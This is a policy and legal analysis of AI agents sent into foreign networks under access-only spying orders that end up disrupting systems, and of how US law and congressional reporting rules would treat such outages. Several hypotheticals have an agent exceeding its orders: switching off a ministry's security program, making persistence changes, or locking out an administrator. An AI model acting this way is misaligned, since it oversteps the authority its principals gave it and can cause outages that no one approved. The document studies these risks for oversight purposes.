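# Keeping AI Intelligence-Collection Agents from Causing Cyber Disruption

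## Spying and disruption in computer networks

States break into foreign computers mainly to gather intelligence, for instance by reading a ministry's mail or copying the plans of a weapon, or to cause disruption by corrupting data, stopping a service or damaging a machine that the computer controls. Secretly entering computers to gather intelligence is called cyber collection, and military doctrine calls much of it exploitation. A cyber effect is the manipulation, disruption, denial, degradation or destruction of computers, networks, what they control or the data on them. Governments routinely spy on one another and expect the same in return, but a cyber effect is more serious. Both begin with the same kind of break-in, and an intruder who intends only to spy can cause damage unintentionally.

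For most of the history of such intrusions, people either typed the commands themselves or wrote programs that ran a fixed series of steps. An AI agent can now do this work. It is a system, usually a language model with access to software tools, that pursues a given goal by repeatedly choosing a step, carrying it out and using the result to choose the next one. A collection agent is an AI system that carries out an intrusion by itself to gather intelligence. It may be given an access-only tasking, which permits it to enter a system, stay there and copy information, but not to disrupt anything.

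Suppose an intelligence service sends a collection agent to copy the mail on a foreign ministry's server, under an access-only tasking. If the operation succeeds, the ministry's staff send and receive their mail as usual and never learn that anyone else has read it. But the tasking describes only the outcome, and to reach it the agent has to move through live machines that other people are using and change some of them.

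### The stages of an intrusion

Intrusions tend to follow the same course. Schneier's *NSA's TAO Head on Internet Offense and Defense* lists six phases from a 2016 talk by Rob Joyce, who then ran the hacking unit of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service. Intruders research the target, break in, establish persistent access, install tools, move from machine to machine, and then collect the data and get it out.

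At the ministry, the agent would first survey what mail software the server runs, which machines face the internet and who looks after them. It would then enter through a software flaw or with a stolen password. To stay in, it would leave an implant, which is software that lets an intruder control a system or copy data from it. It would probably also make a persistence change, an alteration that keeps the access alive through restarts, updates or discovery. The NSA (2018), in its published vocabulary for describing intrusions, notes that an intruder can establish persistence at any time after entry and may use several techniques at once, such as creating new login credentials. The agent would then collect the mail, package it and send it out. The last step is withdrawal, in which the intruder removes the tools and as many traces as possible, though some intruders put this off for years.

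A former US government hacker anonymously described a human-run operation of this kind to Jack Rhysider, who makes the podcast *Darknet Diaries*. Rhysider recognised the techniques from professional training but could not confirm the story, so it is best treated as an informed illustration. The order, about as brief as the one in the ministry example, was to get into a foreign government agency's network and gather specific information. About fifteen people spent six to eight weeks searching the web for the agency's technical staff and anything they had posted about their systems. The team used these posts to work out which database and antivirus software the agency probably ran. Superiors then approved a specific implant and a specific exploit (a means of using a software flaw) based on those findings. The team got in through a web server that the agency had failed to update, waited for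 an administrator to log in, and moved across to the administrator's own computer.

### What spying and attack have in common

That story would have gone almost the same way if the order had been to wreck the database. *Technical and Operational Considerations in Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation*, a chapter from the National Academies' 2009 study of American cyberattack policy, gives the classic explanation. Attacking and spying both require a vulnerability, access to it, and a payload, meaning whatever the intruder does once inside. Only the payload differs. The chapter compares this to breaking into a locked file cabinet, where the weak lock is the vulnerability, a way into the room is the access, and the payload is either destroying the papers or copying them.

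Turning a spying payload into a disruptive one can take little change. The National Academies' companion chapter, *An Intelligence Community Perspective on Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation*, notes that software able to copy a file could "almost as easily" rewrite it, on many systems without leaving evidence. This is truer of an implant with an administrator's powers than of a stolen password that opens one mailbox for reading. A single implant can also carry both functions and wait for a command to switch, and the National Academies judged the extra cost so low that buyers of spying tools might routinely add the means of attack. The NSA's vocabulary puts copying data out of a network in the same final stage, "effect", as modifying, denying and destroying, which is a broader use of the word than the one above.

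Specialists in the law and policy of these operations have reached much the same view. Watford, a US Army lawyer, writes in *A New Framework for Cyber Operations* that one operator using one tool can switch between collecting intelligence, preparing a military operation and applying force within minutes or seconds. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) expects that spying campaigns will mostly remain easy to convert into damaging ones, however far AI advances.

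All of these sources are mainly about a deliberate decision to switch from reading data to damaging systems. An access-only tasking rules that decision out, and the spy's own interests seem to as well. The National Academies observe that secrecy matters far more to a spy than to most attackers, and a server that stops working brings technicians to look at it. But secrecy is also hard to maintain, because a spy wants to remain for months or years, sending data home, while an attacker may need the system only for an afternoon. The spy's implant has to stay compatible with every update and repair the owner makes in that time.

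### Three ways for collection to become disruption

An access-only operation can cause disruption through a crash, a persistence change that goes wrong, or an opportunistic action. An opportunistic action is a step that nobody ordered but that an agent takes because it helps with the task or has become possible.

The simplest way spying can cause disruption is by crashing a system. The agent at the ministry installs an implant that conflicts with the mail server's software, and the server stops. This can happen without an obvious mistake, because a system's response can depend on small details of its configuration, and an intruder rarely knows them all. Some old industrial controllers freeze when a scan merely checks whether they are on the network.

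The hacker in Rhysider's account came close to this kind of accident. A day or so after planting the implant on the administrator's computer, the team looked at images of the screen and saw dozens of open browser tabs. The administrator was trying to find out why Windows was behaving so strangely. Programs were crashing and error messages kept appearing. Between the team's research and the break-in, the administrator had upgraded to a newer version of Windows. The implant ran as intended but conflicted with the new system. The team rebuilt the same machine in its laboratory, installed the implant and saw the same faults.

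A faulty persistence change can take much longer to cause a visible problem. At the ministry, the agent might change how the mail server handles updates so that its implant survives them. A month later, a routine security update could conflict with that change and take down the ministry's mail. By then the agent may have copied everything it was sent to collect.

Spying by GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, seems to have disrupted email at Belgacom, Belgium's largest telecommunications company. By the end of 2011, GCHQ was deep inside the company's network, monitoring the traffic passing through it. In the summer of 2012, staff at a subsidiary complained that they were having trouble receiving email, and technicians could not work out why. The Intercept (2015) reported that the problem returned in June 2013, and was worse, after a Windows update reached the mail server. Microsoft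 could not identify the cause either. Belgacom called in the Dutch security firm Fox-IT, which found files on the server disguised as Microsoft software. These files had allowed the intruder to get around Microsoft's automatic updates and keep its access.

The Intercept does not explain technically how those files disrupted the mail, so the case for blaming them, though fairly strong, rests on the timing and the files' purpose. An episode unrelated to espionage provides firmer evidence that the mechanism is real. Microsoft's *Restart Issues After Installing MS10-015 and the Alureon Rootkit* (2010) describes an investigation into computers that had seemed to work until their owners installed a security update, and then crashed. Microsoft's engineers examined memory records from the machines and traced the crashes to Alureon, malware that had hidden itself in the system and modified it.

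Removing malware after a spying operation does not guarantee safety. In August 2013 GCHQ apparently realised that Belgacom had found its malware, and a remote command deleted parts of it from the company's machines. Other parts remained, according to people familiar with the investigation.

When an agent acts opportunistically, it may cause disruption deliberately, even though no one ordered it to. Suppose the agent at the ministry finds that a security program is blocking its copies of the mail. It switches the program off, and because the ministry's incoming mail passes through the same program, the mail stops. Each step helped with the job. Human intruders are also tempted to commit small acts of sabotage to help them spy. Rhysider mentions a trick in which hackers deliberately make a server misbehave so that an administrator will log in to fix it, which gives them a chance to take over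 the administrator's access. The team in the story did not need the trick, since an administrator soon logged in anyway.

A spy exploring one network may also discover an unknown gateway to another. In a hypothetical case from the National Academies, the first network belongs to a military command and the second to the national leadership, and orders written for the first may be quite inadequate for the second. The National Academies conclude that the rules for a spying operation have to provide for such discoveries in advance. A human team can often pause and make a telephone call instead of relying on advance rules.

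### What an agent changes

A fixed program cannot act on an opportunity its programmer did not plan for. The National Academies give the hypothetical example of a program that searches a computer's hard drive for signs that the owner heads a foreign intelligence service. If it finds them, it emails out the files; otherwise, it erases itself. The program may still crash the computer, but its programmer chose every branch beforehand, so a reviewer can read them all and a tester can run them on a copy of the target.

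In the operation that the hacker described to Rhysider, superiors approved a named implant and a named exploit for an environment that the team had spent weeks describing. This kind of approval works less well for an agent, which chooses its steps as it goes. Someone who approves a collection agent's mission can specify the goal, the tools it may use and the limits it must respect, but cannot review every step in advance.

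Speed and scale make mistakes harder to contain. The hacker's team had one misbehaving computer, and its members could stop, look at the screen and test the implant in a laboratory. A collection agent may be working on many servers at once. If the ministries of ten countries run the same mail software, an agent that finds a persistence change that works on one has good reason to make it on the other nine, and a single update could then bring down all ten. The National Academies made a similar point about automation long before such agents existed, noting that a method that compromises one machine can compromise a thousand that run the same software.

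An agent may also interpret an order more broadly than a human intelligence officer would. An officer told to copy a ministry's mail and keep the access open knows without being told that the mail must keep flowing, because the officer has a career to protect, has heard of diplomatic rows, and can guess how superiors would react. An agent might take "keep the access open" to include locking out an administrator who is about to close it. The access-only limit is supposed to forbid that, but the agent still has to recognise that a step it regards as housekeeping will count as disruption for someone else.

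An agent need not be clumsier than people. It could check the version of Windows immediately before installing an implant, and avoid the mistake that the hacker's team made despite weeks of research. It might also finish sooner. Lohn suggests that if AI shortens campaigns, attackers will have less need to plant destructive tools in advance under cover of spying. A shorter operation would also have to survive fewer updates. But Lohn expects long-term spying to keep its value or gain some, and a service that can keep an agent in a foreign mail server for three years will not often withdraw it after a few days.

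### Why the line matters

Watford argues that governments need to distinguish spying from military action so that someone with the proper authority orders the operation and someone answers for it to the right overseers afterwards. In the United States, both the authority and the oversight depend on the kind of operation. Lawyers refer to the two kinds by parts of the US Code, Title 10 for military operations and Title 50 for intelligence. If an agent sent to spy knocks out the ministry's mail, it has done something that the people who approved its mission did not authorize and perhaps had no power to authorize.

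The ministry can see a dead server and an implant, but not what the agent was tasked to do. The National Academies warned that the target of an intrusion may be unable to tell spying from attack, especially at first, and may make bad decisions as a result. Lohn suggests that defenders who captured an intruding AI agent might question it, or run it in a sealed environment, to learn whether it would ever do damage. But Lohn says this would offer limited comfort, since the defenders should assume that the intruder could easily update the agent or swap it for a more aggressive one.

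Belgium's response to the Belgacom intrusion gives some idea of what happens when a fault exposes spying. According to The Intercept's *How U.K. Spies Hacked a European Ally and Got Away With It* (2018), the company had to replace thousands of computers, which cost several million euros. The prime minister, Elio di Rupo, called the hack a "violation", and a federal prosecutor opened a criminal investigation, but it made little progress. Europol, the EU's police agency, declined to help, prosecutors feared a diplomatic dispute, and people close to the case expected no sanctions, compensation or apology.

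But Britain was an ally, leaked documents soon showed that GCHQ had been trying to collect communications, and the visible damage was some missing email. A foreign ministry that lost its email during a crisis and found a rival's implant on the server would have much less reason to assume that the rival had only been spying.

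## US law: Title 10, Title 50 and the two kinds of operation

If an American service had sent the agent into the foreign ministry's mail server, the legal rules would depend on whether an intelligence agency or a military unit was running it, though the agent's work would be much the same. Lawyers use "Title 10" and "Title 50", two parts of the U.S. Code (the collection of federal statutes), as shorthand for military operations and intelligence. Title 10 deals with the armed forces. Title 50, "War and National Defense", contains the National Security Act of 1947, which created the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and includes the rules on covert action and on reporting intelligence work to Congress.

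### Why the shorthand misleads

Watford calls the idea of a strict divide "as widely held as it is inherently misleading". American armies have used spies since George Washington's first campaigns. Executive Order 12333, the 1981 order that assigns intelligence duties across the government, directs the secretary of defense to collect intelligence, by clandestine means if necessary. Title 50 itself authorizes the Defense Department's intelligence work. The department's 2018 joint manual on cyberspace operations, *JP 3-12*, includes a table of relevant laws that lists military commands and services alongside the intelligence agencies under Title 50.

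The NSA belongs to both the Defense Department and the intelligence community. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), its director also leads US Cyber Command, which the Pentagon set up in 2009 to run military operations in computer networks. General Joshua Rudd was confirmed to both posts in March 2026 and still held them in September (Matishak, *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, 2026). One general is therefore responsible for an agency that might want to read the ministry's mail and a command that might want to stop that mail. Rudd is now reorganising the NSA to get its intelligence to battlefields faster, and outsiders don't seem to know yet how that will change its relationship with Cyber Command.

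On the military side, Cyber Command's budget request for "AI for Cyber Operations" also rose, from $5 million in fiscal 2026 to $138 million in fiscal 2027, according to Matishak's *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (2026). The command says it wants to help its operators process data, spot malicious activity and respond to threats faster than people can alone. Those uses don't amount to an agent that breaks into networks by itself, but they make the question of which rules would govern such an agent less hypothetical.

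### Exploitation and attack in military doctrine

The armed forces' terms for spying and disruption do not follow the division between Title 10 and Title 50. In the 2018 manual, the Department of Defense uses "cyberspace exploitation" for military intelligence work in networks, gaining and keeping access, mapping a network and moving within it, and placing tools there for later use. Any action in an adversary's or a third party's network counts as exploitation unless it creates the effects of an attack.

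A "cyberspace attack" is an action that creates "noticeable denial effects" in a network, or that manipulates information to cause such effects in the physical world. Denial can degrade a system, cutting its capacity by some percentage; disrupt it, stopping it completely for a time; or destroy it, stopping it beyond repair, at least for the length of the conflict. According to the manual, users can be expected to notice an attack eventually, because it takes away something they could do before.

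The military classifies a mission by what the person ordering it intends, but it classifies each action within the mission "exclusively by the types of effects" that the action creates. If a mission to copy the ministry's mail accidentally stops the mail server, the mission is still collection, but the step that stopped the server is, read literally, an attack. This rule was probably not written with accidents in mind, since the manual adds that planners of a disruption normally set its start and stop times. Even so, the manual calls for commanders and their staffs to understand clearly which actions their current order authorizes, and an order that permits only exploitation does not permit taking down a mail server.

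The manual's use of "offensive" can also mislead, because the military applies the word to any mission outside friendly networks that is not meant to defend those networks from a threat. An operation that only copies a ministry's email can therefore count as an offensive cyberspace operation.

It is hard to say how much of this is still in force. The Pentagon replaced the manual in December 2022, and the new edition is unclassified but open only to people with a Defense Department access card, according to DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines expeditionary cyberspace operations* (2023). The 2018 definitions are the latest that the public can read in full.

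### Covert action and its exceptions

Most spying is secret, but American law uses the term "covert action" in a narrower sense. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2019) defines a clandestine operation as one in which the government hides the activity itself, and a covert one as one in which it hides who is behind the activity, so that it can plausibly deny responsibility. A collection agent on a mail server is clandestine, since the ministry is never supposed to notice it.

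Section 3093 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code defines covert action as US government activity "to influence political, economic, or military conditions abroad", where the government intends that its role will not be apparent or publicly acknowledged. The president must personally approve any such action by determining, in a written document called a finding, that it supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. No agency may spend money on covert action without a finding. In an emergency the president may decide first, but someone must record the decision at the time, and the written finding must follow within 48 hours. Otherwise, a finding cannot approve anything that has already happened. The House and Senate intelligence committees normally receive the finding before the action begins, though in extraordinary circumstances the president may show it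 only to eight senior members of Congress and any other congressional leaders the president chooses.

Congress then listed activities that do not count as covert action, however secret they are. These include activities "the primary purpose of which is to acquire intelligence", and "traditional" military activities and routine support for them. If the CIA or NSA runs a collection agent on an access-only tasking, it depends on the intelligence exception. A military unit running one might rely on either exception.

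Congress has loosened the wording of the intelligence exception. Watford traces the rules to the Hughes-Ryan Amendment of 1974, which first required a presidential finding for CIA operations abroad. It exempted only activities "intended solely for obtaining necessary intelligence". When Congress wrote the present definition in 1991, it replaced "solely" with "primary purpose". An operation meant mainly to read the ministry's mail and partly to hamper its work would have needed a finding under the older wording, but may not need one now.

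The military exception was more contentious. In 1990 a Senate committee said that a military operation the United States did not intend to acknowledge was not a traditional military activity, and so would need a finding like any other covert action. The Pentagon objected, and President George H. W. Bush vetoed that year's bill. Under the compromise that followed, an unacknowledged operation could still qualify as a traditional military activity if military personnel commanded and carried it out, and if open hostilities were under way or expected. These tests appear in committee reports, not in the statute. It is somewhat unclear whether military personnel carry out an operation when an AI agent chooses its own steps, although lawyers would probably treat the agent as the unit's tool.

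### Secret military operations in networks

The requirement of hostilities was a poor fit for cyber operations, because the military wants to enter foreign systems long before any fighting is expected, and often where none ever comes. Congress resolved this in 2018 by expanding section 394 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. A clandestine military operation in cyberspace now counts as a traditional military activity, and so is not covert action. Congress also affirmed that the military may conduct operations short of hostilities, including for "preparation of the environment", which covers getting into networks that commanders might need later.

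The president or the secretary of defense must have authorized the operation, and it must serve one of several listed purposes, such as defending against cyberattacks or carrying out a military plan. One of those purposes is whatever the president or the secretary directs, so the purpose requirement adds little to the authorization requirement.

The definition of "clandestine" in section 394 covers operations where the intent is that they "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly", a key phrase taken from the definition of covert action. The distinction between hiding an activity and hiding its sponsor has therefore lost much of its legal importance for the military in cyberspace. Cyber Command may do some things without a presidential finding that the CIA would need one to do.

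In exchange, the Pentagon has to report to the congressional defense committees, which are the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses. The secretary briefs them each quarter on the previous quarter's military operations in cyberspace. Under section 395 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the secretary must also notify them in writing within 48 hours after any "sensitive military cyber operation."

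An operation is sensitive in this sense only if the armed forces carry it out and it "is intended to achieve a cyber effect" against a foreign terrorist organisation or a country. The duty applies only where US forces are not in hostilities, or where the government has not publicly acknowledged that they are. The operation must also be risky. It meets this test if officials judged its likely collateral effects, the intelligence it could gain or lose, the probability of political retaliation or the probability of unwanted detection to be medium or high. It also meets the test if it results in medium or high collateral effects, and the secretary may add other operations at will. Congress therefore provided for damage that exceeds the plan, but only in operations intended to cause a cyber effect.

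A companion provision, section 396, requires notice within 48 hours after the military uses "as a weapon" a cyber capability that a military department has legally reviewed and approved for that use. The rule would not ordinarily apply to a spying implant that crashes a server, because nobody would have approved the implant as a weapon or meant to use it as one. It could apply to an implant built for both spying and attack, of the kind the National Academies described in 2009, if someone used the implant's destructive function.

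### What the intelligence committees must hear

Section 3091 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code separately requires the president to keep the congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones still in preparation. Congress specified that these rules do not require the committees' approval before an activity starts. The president must also ensure that the committees hear promptly of any illegal intelligence activity and any corrective action taken or planned.

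Section 3092 of Title 50 similarly requires the director of national intelligence and the head of every department or agency involved in intelligence work to inform the congressional intelligence committees of "any significant intelligence failure". The report must be in writing, give the relevant facts and explain why the failure matters. The section does not cover covert action, which has its own reporting rules. It does not define a failure or set a deadline in hours or days. The director sets the standards for these reports, and the duty to inform is subject to "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods.

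### When the agent takes the server down

Suppose the NSA is running the agent as an intelligence operation, and the agent's implant conflicts with the ministry's mail software and stops the server. The crash almost certainly does not turn the operation into covert action. Section 3093 defines covert action by its purpose, and the purpose of this operation was to acquire intelligence. It was not meant to influence conditions in the foreign country, so it falls outside the definition even without relying on the exceptions.

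An opportunistic action is harder to classify, though probably not by much. If the agent switches off the security program that is blocking its copies, it disrupts something deliberately, but it does so in order to collect. If the relevant "activity" is the whole operation, the primary purpose is plainly intelligence. Even if each step counts separately, this step was a means of getting the mail. On that reasoning, the exception would cover a good deal of damage. It would stop covering the operation if the agent did something that collection cannot explain, such as altering the text of the ministry's cables.

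The harder question is whose purpose counts. Congress wrote the exception for operations in which people chose the steps, but an agent's controllers choose only a goal and some limits. Lawyers would most likely look to what the controllers ordered. This favours the government, because an access-only tasking very clearly states an intelligence purpose. It also gives the controllers less reason to ask what the agent might do along the way.

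The NSA would still have to tell the intelligence committees, because an operation against a foreign ministry is an intelligence activity whether or not it breaks anything, and the agency must keep the committees currently informed of such activities. Whether it must also report the outage in writing depends on whether the outage is a significant intelligence failure. An agency that had already copied all the mail it wanted might argue that the operation succeeded and the outage was an unfortunate side effect. That argument would be weak if the ministry's technicians had found the implant, because the United States would then have lost its access and might also face a diplomatic dispute. It would be stronger if the server came back after an hour and nobody at the ministry looked further.

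It is also unclear whether the crash would be an illegal activity, which the president must report promptly. An accident during an authorized operation is probably not illegal just because it did harm. The case is harder to decide if the agent broke an express limit in its orders, and section 3091 does not define illegal activity in a way that settles it.

Now suppose Cyber Command is running the same agent under Title 10. The operation could meet nearly every condition for the 48-hour notice. The armed forces carried it out, the military would class it as offensive, the United States is not in hostilities with the country, and a ministry's loss of email may well count as a medium collateral effect. But section 395 applies only to operations intended to cause a cyber effect, and nobody intended one here. The secretary's power to add operations does not change this, because it replaces only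 the risk test. The secretary could still choose to tell the committees. Otherwise they would learn of the outage at the quarterly briefing, if at all, and might not hear until April or later about a server that failed in the first week of January.

Section 395 does not define "cyber effect", though presidential directives since 2012 have supplied definitions that bear on its meaning. The line between exploitation and attack in the 2018 manual fits the statute better than a reading that includes any manipulation of a computer. The broader reading would support the opposite result, because an agent that alters the server's update settings to keep its access would have caused an effect on purpose, and so would whoever ordered it to stay. But it would also make nearly every implant the military plants a candidate for notice within 48 hours, and Congress is unlikely to have meant that when it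 also provided for routine quarterly briefings.

That line does not settle the case of the security program, because the agent chose to disable it and the statute covers an operation that "is intended" to achieve an effect without specifying whose intent counts. The military must give prompt notice if an agent's choice counts, but if only a person's does, it could avoid that requirement by delegating a disruptive choice to software. The second reading is worse for oversight, though it is closer to how lawyers normally speak of intention.

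The intelligence committees might not hear of the military's outage either. Their reporting rules apply to every department involved in intelligence activities, which would seem to include Cyber Command when it copies a ministry's mail. Watford notes the argument that the label "traditional military activity" exempts an operation only from the rules on covert action, not from other intelligence reporting. But the law professor Robert Chesney, whom Watford cites, says the government has not read the label that way in practice. The same crash could therefore be reported in writing to the intelligence committees in one case and mentioned in a briefing to the defense committees months later in the other.

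### When the controllers know and let it continue

All of this changes somewhat when the agent's controllers learn that the ministry's mail is down. They might withdraw the implant, try to repair the fault, or do nothing. If they do nothing, their reason matters.

If they leave the implant in place to keep collecting mail, and regard the outage as an unwanted side effect, the primary purpose is still intelligence. But they can no longer call the outage unforeseen, and an agency that knows of a continuing outage and does not report it can hardly claim to be keeping the committees currently informed.

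The legal position is different if the controllers leave the agent in place because the outage is useful. For example, the agent may have copied everything it was sent to collect, and the controllers may keep it on the server only so that the ministry has no email during a week of negotiations. The operation is then an attempt to influence political conditions abroad while hiding the American role, and its primary purpose is no longer to collect intelligence. An intelligence agency would need a presidential finding for this. The 48-hour allowance in section 3093 would not cover an official who made the decision alone, because the 48 hours run from a decision by the president. A later finding could authorize the operation from then on, but not for the days already past. The agency would have conducted and paid for a covert action without approval, and the president would have to report it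 promptly as illegal.

A case between these would probably be more common: the controllers still want the mail and are also pleased that the ministry cannot use it. The agency can rely on the word "primary" to argue that it needs no finding. Outsiders would find that hard to test, since the evidence is what a few people were thinking when they decided to do nothing.

A military unit's decision to let the outage continue could supply the missing intention, and the 48-hour notice requirement would then apply if the operation met the other tests. The start of the 48 hours is less certain. The secretary must give notice within 48 hours "following such operation", but an implant may stay on a server for years. Notice is due within days if the operation is the decision to keep the mail down, but may not be due until the military withdraws if the operation is the whole intrusion.

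A local commander who turns a collection accident into sabotage may also lack the necessary authorization. Congress guaranteed the status of traditional military activity only to clandestine operations that the president or the secretary has authorized. The government could still argue that the sabotage was a traditional military activity in the general sense of the 1991 law. But if no hostilities were expected, it would be relying on the exception that section 394 was supposed to make unnecessary.

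These duties also depend on someone learning of the disruption. A human operator who crashes a server will often see it happen. An agent collecting from ten ministries at once might log a failed connection, move on to the next server and try again later. Its controllers might first learn of the outage from news reports.

### Whether the divide still makes sense

Watford thinks the divide is outdated and proposes that the law recognize that one military operation can be both a traditional military activity and intelligence collection, as already happens. Watford would then move oversight of military-led collection from the intelligence committees to the armed services committees and leave oversight of civilian agencies unchanged.

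Watford draws on two earlier writers who reached similar conclusions about operations outside computer networks. Chesney described how the CIA and the military converged after the September 2001 attacks. The CIA ran a campaign of drone strikes that resembled an air force's, while military special operations units took on intelligence work such as tracing terrorists' money. Andru Wall argued in 2011 that treating the two spheres as mutually exclusive is a legal mistake and "operationally dangerous", because it sets agencies against each other and makes lawful military operations look suspect. Wall proposed that oversight follow control and funding. In Wall's view, the intelligence committees were trying to supervise military intelligence units whose budgets they did not control.

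The argument for keeping the divide is based on why Congress created the intelligence committees. In 1975 two congressional inquiries, led by Senator Frank Church and Representative Otis Pike, examined abuses by the CIA and other agencies and recommended permanent committees to oversee secret activities. The House intelligence committee complained in 2009 that the Pentagon was escaping this oversight. It said that clandestine military collection carries the same diplomatic risks as any other spying, yet the department was calling it preparation for military operations on "the slightest nexus of a theoretical, distant military operation". As a result, the intelligence committees did not see this collection, and the defense committees could not be expected to look beyond their own jurisdiction.

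Watford answers that the military was not hiding anything and blames a statute that treats military activity and intelligence as separate. Wall adds that "oversight by the armed services committees is still congressional oversight". Both points are fair, but neither fully answers the House committee's complaint. If a foreign ministry finds an implant on its failed server, the diplomatic risk is the same whichever committee was responsible for the operation. Some committee with the time and expertise to ask about that risk needs to hear of the operation early enough to act.

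The collection agent strengthens Watford's description of the problem, since there may be no moment at which a lawyer could say that its operation had passed from one title to the other. But it also gives a reason for caution about the remedy. The intelligence committees have a right to hear about failures, whatever anyone intended, while the defense committees have a right to prompt notice only when someone intended to cause an effect. If Congress moved oversight of military collection from the intelligence committees to the defense committees and changed nothing else, it would lose the rule that covers accidental outages. It could avoid this by requiring prompt notice whenever a military intrusion takes a foreign system out of service, intentionally or not.

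## US presidential definitions of collection and effects, 2012 to 2026

Congress did not define "cyber effect" in its reporting rules, but the White House has written its own definitions. In October 2012, President Barack Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, a top-secret document that leaked in 2013. On 12 August 2026, President Donald Trump signed a public memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, which creates a government-controlled program for private companies to hack foreign criminal groups. Many of the memorandum's key phrases match the 2012 directive word for word, but the definitions relate to each other differently. Under the newer ones, a spying operation that accidentally crashes a server can count as both spying and disruption.

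### Obama's directive

PPD-20 defines a cyber effect as anything from manipulation to destruction, with no minimum severity. Changing a single setting is manipulation, so an intruder who does more than read data will usually create an effect.

Taken alone, that would have made most spying look like an attack. The White House avoided this through its definition of cyber collection. An operation is collection if its primary purpose is to gather intelligence, including information for later operations, and the intruders intend to remain undetected and either enter without the owner's permission or exceed the access they have. Collection also includes actions that are "essential and inherent" to enabling it, such as hiding the intrusion or who is behind it, "even if they create cyber effects".

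The directive's other main categories were defensive and offensive cyber effects operations. Defensive ones responded to imminent threats, continuing attacks or other malicious activity against US interests. Both kinds had to be "intended to enable or produce cyber effects" outside US government networks, and their definitions excluded collection, so an operation could not count as both collection and an effects operation. If an agent sent to copy a foreign ministry's mail had accidentally crashed the server, the operation would still have counted as collection, because its main purpose was intelligence and nobody intended the crash.

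Most of the directive's rules applied only to effects operations, and Obama left the existing procedures for collection unchanged. Before an effects operation, the government normally needed consent from any country where it expected effects, except in self-defense, in military actions the president had approved, or in other cases the president allowed. Agencies had to coordinate with the State Department and the senior intelligence officer in the country. They also had to make reasonable efforts to identify private companies that might be harmed and notify them where appropriate, and they had to report to the president every year.

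One important exception was that the president had to approve any cyber operation, including collection, that the head of the responsible agency judged "reasonably likely to result in 'significant consequences'". These consequences were deaths, significant retaliation against the United States, significant property damage, serious harm to US foreign policy, or a serious economic impact on the country. The list covers harm from getting caught as well as harm from breaking something, so spying on a close ally might have needed the president's approval even if every computer kept working.

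This rule depended on a forecast, which is harder to make when an agent carries out the operation. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has a 1 percent chance of causing a sufficiently serious outage on each server it enters, and that the failures are independent. An outage on any particular server would not be reasonably likely, but the chance of at least one across a hundred servers is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. An agency head would probably have to ask the president if the whole campaign counted as one operation, but not if each server counted as a separate one. The 63 percent figure would be lower if the servers ran the same software, because they would tend to fail together.

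### The classified rules since 2018

Trump revoked PPD-20 in 2018 and replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which is still classified. Cooper and Chertoff (2026) write in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* that the stated purpose was to let military commanders conduct cyber operations more freely. The law firm Wiley's alert, *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026), describes NSPM-13 as delegating authority under Title 10 for Cyber Command's operations.

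The public does not know whether NSPM-13 kept the phrase "essential and inherent", or whether a president must still approve spying that is likely to have serious consequences. Cooper and Chertoff also mention "successor policies", so the 2018 text may be partly out of date. In *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*, DiMolfetta reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that the second Trump administration planned to re-examine NSPM-13 while carrying out its new cybersecurity strategy, which came out in March 2026. The government does not seem to have published any revision of NSPM-13.

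The year matters when citing these documents because their numbering has restarted. HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* (2026) covers a memorandum Trump signed in June 2026 on protecting the government's own systems.

### Trump's memorandum

Under the August 2026 program, a company can propose an operation against a foreign group that commits cyber-enabled crime against Americans or American interests. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, decide whether to approve the operation. The company works under contract to one of those departments. The program is in the National Coordination Center, which is part of a homeland security task force.

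The memorandum does not govern the NSA or Cyber Command. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), presents the program as a tool for federal law enforcement, and a clause in the memorandum leaves the legal authority of every department and agency unchanged. The memorandum involves the military and the intelligence agencies mainly because the program's operations must not conflict with theirs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) summarizes a panel at which Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, stressed that the memorandum creates no new legal authority.

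The directors also could not send a company's agent into a foreign ministry's mail server, because a target group may not be "an institutional part of a foreign government" or operate wholly under such a government's direction. But officials must assume that a group has no such connection unless clear intelligence establishes one. Cooper and Chertoff suggest that the White House may have been thinking of criminal groups that some governments use as proxies. A company's agent sent after criminals could therefore end up inside a foreign intelligence service's computer.

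The memorandum is still the most recent public text in which the White House has tried to separate spying from disruption. Its definition of a "Cyber Surveillance Operation" closely follows Obama's definition of collection, with the same primary purpose, intent to remain undetected and entry without permission. It also includes actions "essential and inherent" to surveillance, but it replaces Obama's phrase "even if they create cyber effects" with a limited example. Surveillance may involve manipulation or "temporary disruption", but not if the intention is to cause physical effects or to interfere with the use of infrastructure.

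The 2026 definition of a "Cyber Effects Operation" covers any activity in a network that "results in" manipulation, disruption, denial, degradation or destruction, the same five words Obama used to define an effect. Unlike Obama's definition of effects operations, it does not require the activity to be intended to enable or produce effects, and it does not exclude collection.

Suppose a company's agent is copying payment records from a server rented by a ransomware group when its implant conflicts with the server's software and crashes the server. This was a surveillance operation, because its main purpose was to collect information and the agent was trying to stay hidden, but it was also an effects operation, because it resulted in disruption.

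A lawyer for the company could argue that the specific allowance for temporary disruption should override the general definition of an effects operation. The obvious reply is that a crash is not essential to surveillance. The lawyer might then say that installing the implant was the relevant action and was essential, and that the crash was only a result of it. That reading seems fair if the server soon comes back, but much less convincing if it never restarts, because the disruption is then not temporary.

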